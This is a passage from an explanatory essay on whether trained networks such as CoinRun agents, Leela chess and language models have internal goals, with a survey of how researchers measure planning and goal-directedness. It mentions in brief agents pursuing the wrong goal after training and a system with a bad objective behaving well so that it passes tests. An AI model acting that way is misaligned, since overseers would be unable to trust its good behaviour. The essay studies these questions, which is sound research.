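This is planning by any ordinary standard, but it's less clear whether the network has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The targets seem to influence the plan mainly as starting points for routes, and when routes conflict, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one. A classical program would instead score each finished plan with a separate function.

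The interventions also changed the agent's route but not its purpose, since it still solved the level. An agent could plan perfectly toward the wrong goal. To find out whether this one is trying to reach targets or just squares that look like the training targets, researchers would need a test that separates the two, as CoinRun's did.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela doesn't always act on its look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles".

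The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of the forgotten puzzles. The network's look-ahead was still working, since future moves affected its calculations. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favoured safe positions over aggressive ones. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to counter this preference, it found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

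The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The two outputs ranked the moves differently, as the actor and critic did in CoinRun.

So we can't predict what a network will do just from finding look-ahead in it. A programmer who finds `search(board, score)` in a chess program knows the result decides the move, because the next line returns it. In Leela, look-ahead is only one of several influences on the move, and a learned preference for safety can outweigh it even when checkmate is available.

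### Do language models plan ahead?

Language models produce one token at a time, but some prepare for later words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. The model must contain a representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the words the model produces before that one.

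One study tested whether language models anticipate later words, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models whose internals were examined, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. It had features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly chosen "a", making such features five times as strong often corrected the choice.

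That is planning one word ahead. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they had often selected the rhyme in advance, but even the large ones rarely chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that it's easy to overestimate how much a model plans from probes alone. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the end of the first line of a poem could read information about the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal numbers at that point with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which continued to rely on the rhyming word itself.

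Even in Gemma, the plan lasts for only one line. A language model working as an agent can write down a plan and follow it for hours, but then much of the plan is in the context, where a user or another program can change it. Neither kind of plan is good evidence that the model has a goal it would keep in a different conversation.

### When is it right to speak of a goal?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a goal inside the system. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. People can use the laws of physics, use its design, or assume that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. Nobody can predict a good chess program's next move from its circuits, but people who assume it wants to win can often predict correctly that it will save its queen. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can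 be reliably predicted this way has goals.

Langosco and colleagues used a mathematical version of this idea. They calculated how probable a path through a small grid would be for an agent pursuing some goal and for a device following some fixed rule. An agent that went to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 7%. The results depend on which goals and rules are included, and they admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger problems.

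*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse that turns right to get cheese should stop turning right once that no longer leads to cheese.

Whether a trained system has a goal can depend on whether the test includes retraining. If someone moves the coin in CoinRun and trains a new agent, that agent will learn to go to the coin's new location. The old agent, with its weights fixed, keeps moving right. By this test, reaching the coin is a goal of the training process and network together, but not of the finished network alone.

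MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton's method for other reasons in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). The method can give different answers for two descriptions of essentially the same situation, and its answer is always yes or no. They prefer to measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, which allows for degrees of goal-directedness and is closer to Dennett's view.

These approaches don't separate wanting something from being good at it. A weak chess player may want to win just as much as a strong one. To correct for this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what models achieve with what their abilities should allow:

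goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and the model measures single blocks accurately enough that its towers could average 16.8 cm. If they actually average 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

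Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025, and most scored below 1. A model that measured a block many times when asked only for its height typically took fewer measurements when this was one step in building a tower. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only a little. Results for current models could be quite different.

This measures how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone has given it. It doesn't show whether the model has goals of its own. A very high score could be worrying as well as useful, because a system that uses every ability to reach its goal may use unethical means. A more recent paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), combines behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. It warns that success on a task becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems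 improve, because a system with a bad objective may still have reasons to behave well.

### Does learning to learn make an internal objective more likely?

Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that some meta-learning research came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. Their example was recurrent networks such as RL², which learn new tasks while their weights stay fixed. These networks fit the conditions in the argument well because they have memory and are trained on many different tasks. A general procedure for working out what to do is then more useful than a separate habit for each task.

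RL² agents also receive their last reward as an input. This makes Turner's argument weaker, because reward is no longer only a number in the training code. To do well, the network has to change its behaviour according to which actions have led to reward, as the tile-uncovering agent does after it finds a red tile. If the rewards change in a way that resembles its training tasks, such an agent can adapt without retraining, so it can pass a version of Kenton's test that the CoinRun agent fails.

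But it doesn't need an explicit objective or a search to do this. A rule such as "repeat what worked" could be enough for simple tasks. The best example of a learned objective comes from von Oswald and colleagues' small transformers, whose weights carried out gradient descent on the examples in their input. Their inner objective was the error on those examples, which closely matched what people had trained them to reduce. This objective lasted only as long as the input was present.

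Other forms of meta-learning give less reason to expect a hidden objective, because people still choose the inner loss in MAML and the loss that a learned optimizer such as VeLO minimizes. Meta-learning makes an internal learning procedure more likely because it trains for one. In networks like RL², it probably also makes an internal objective more likely, but there is little evidence that this objective would last beyond the current task.

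### Whose goal is it?

Language models raise a further problem, because one set of weights can produce many different speakers. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Nature* in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. When it writes "I want to help", it is writing a character's words, and it could continue a villain's speech just as fluently.

In a guessing game, a person who says "I'm thinking of an object" normally has one in mind, but a language model may not have picked one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the model can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, a model could describe its goals convincingly even if no single goal guided what it said before.

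Some of the research on emergent misalignment supports this view, because features for different characters affected how the fine-tuned models behaved. But companies now work hard to train one consistent character, as Anthropic does with Claude. The more reliably a model keeps to that character across prompts and tasks, the less it matters in practice whether the goals belong to the model or to the role, since a model with access to a bank account can spend real money in either case.

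The distinction still matters for testing, because if a model's goals depend on the character it is playing, good behaviour in one role is weak evidence of how it will behave in others. Researchers would have to vary the prompt as deliberately as Langosco and colleagues varied the coin's position, and they can't try every prompt.
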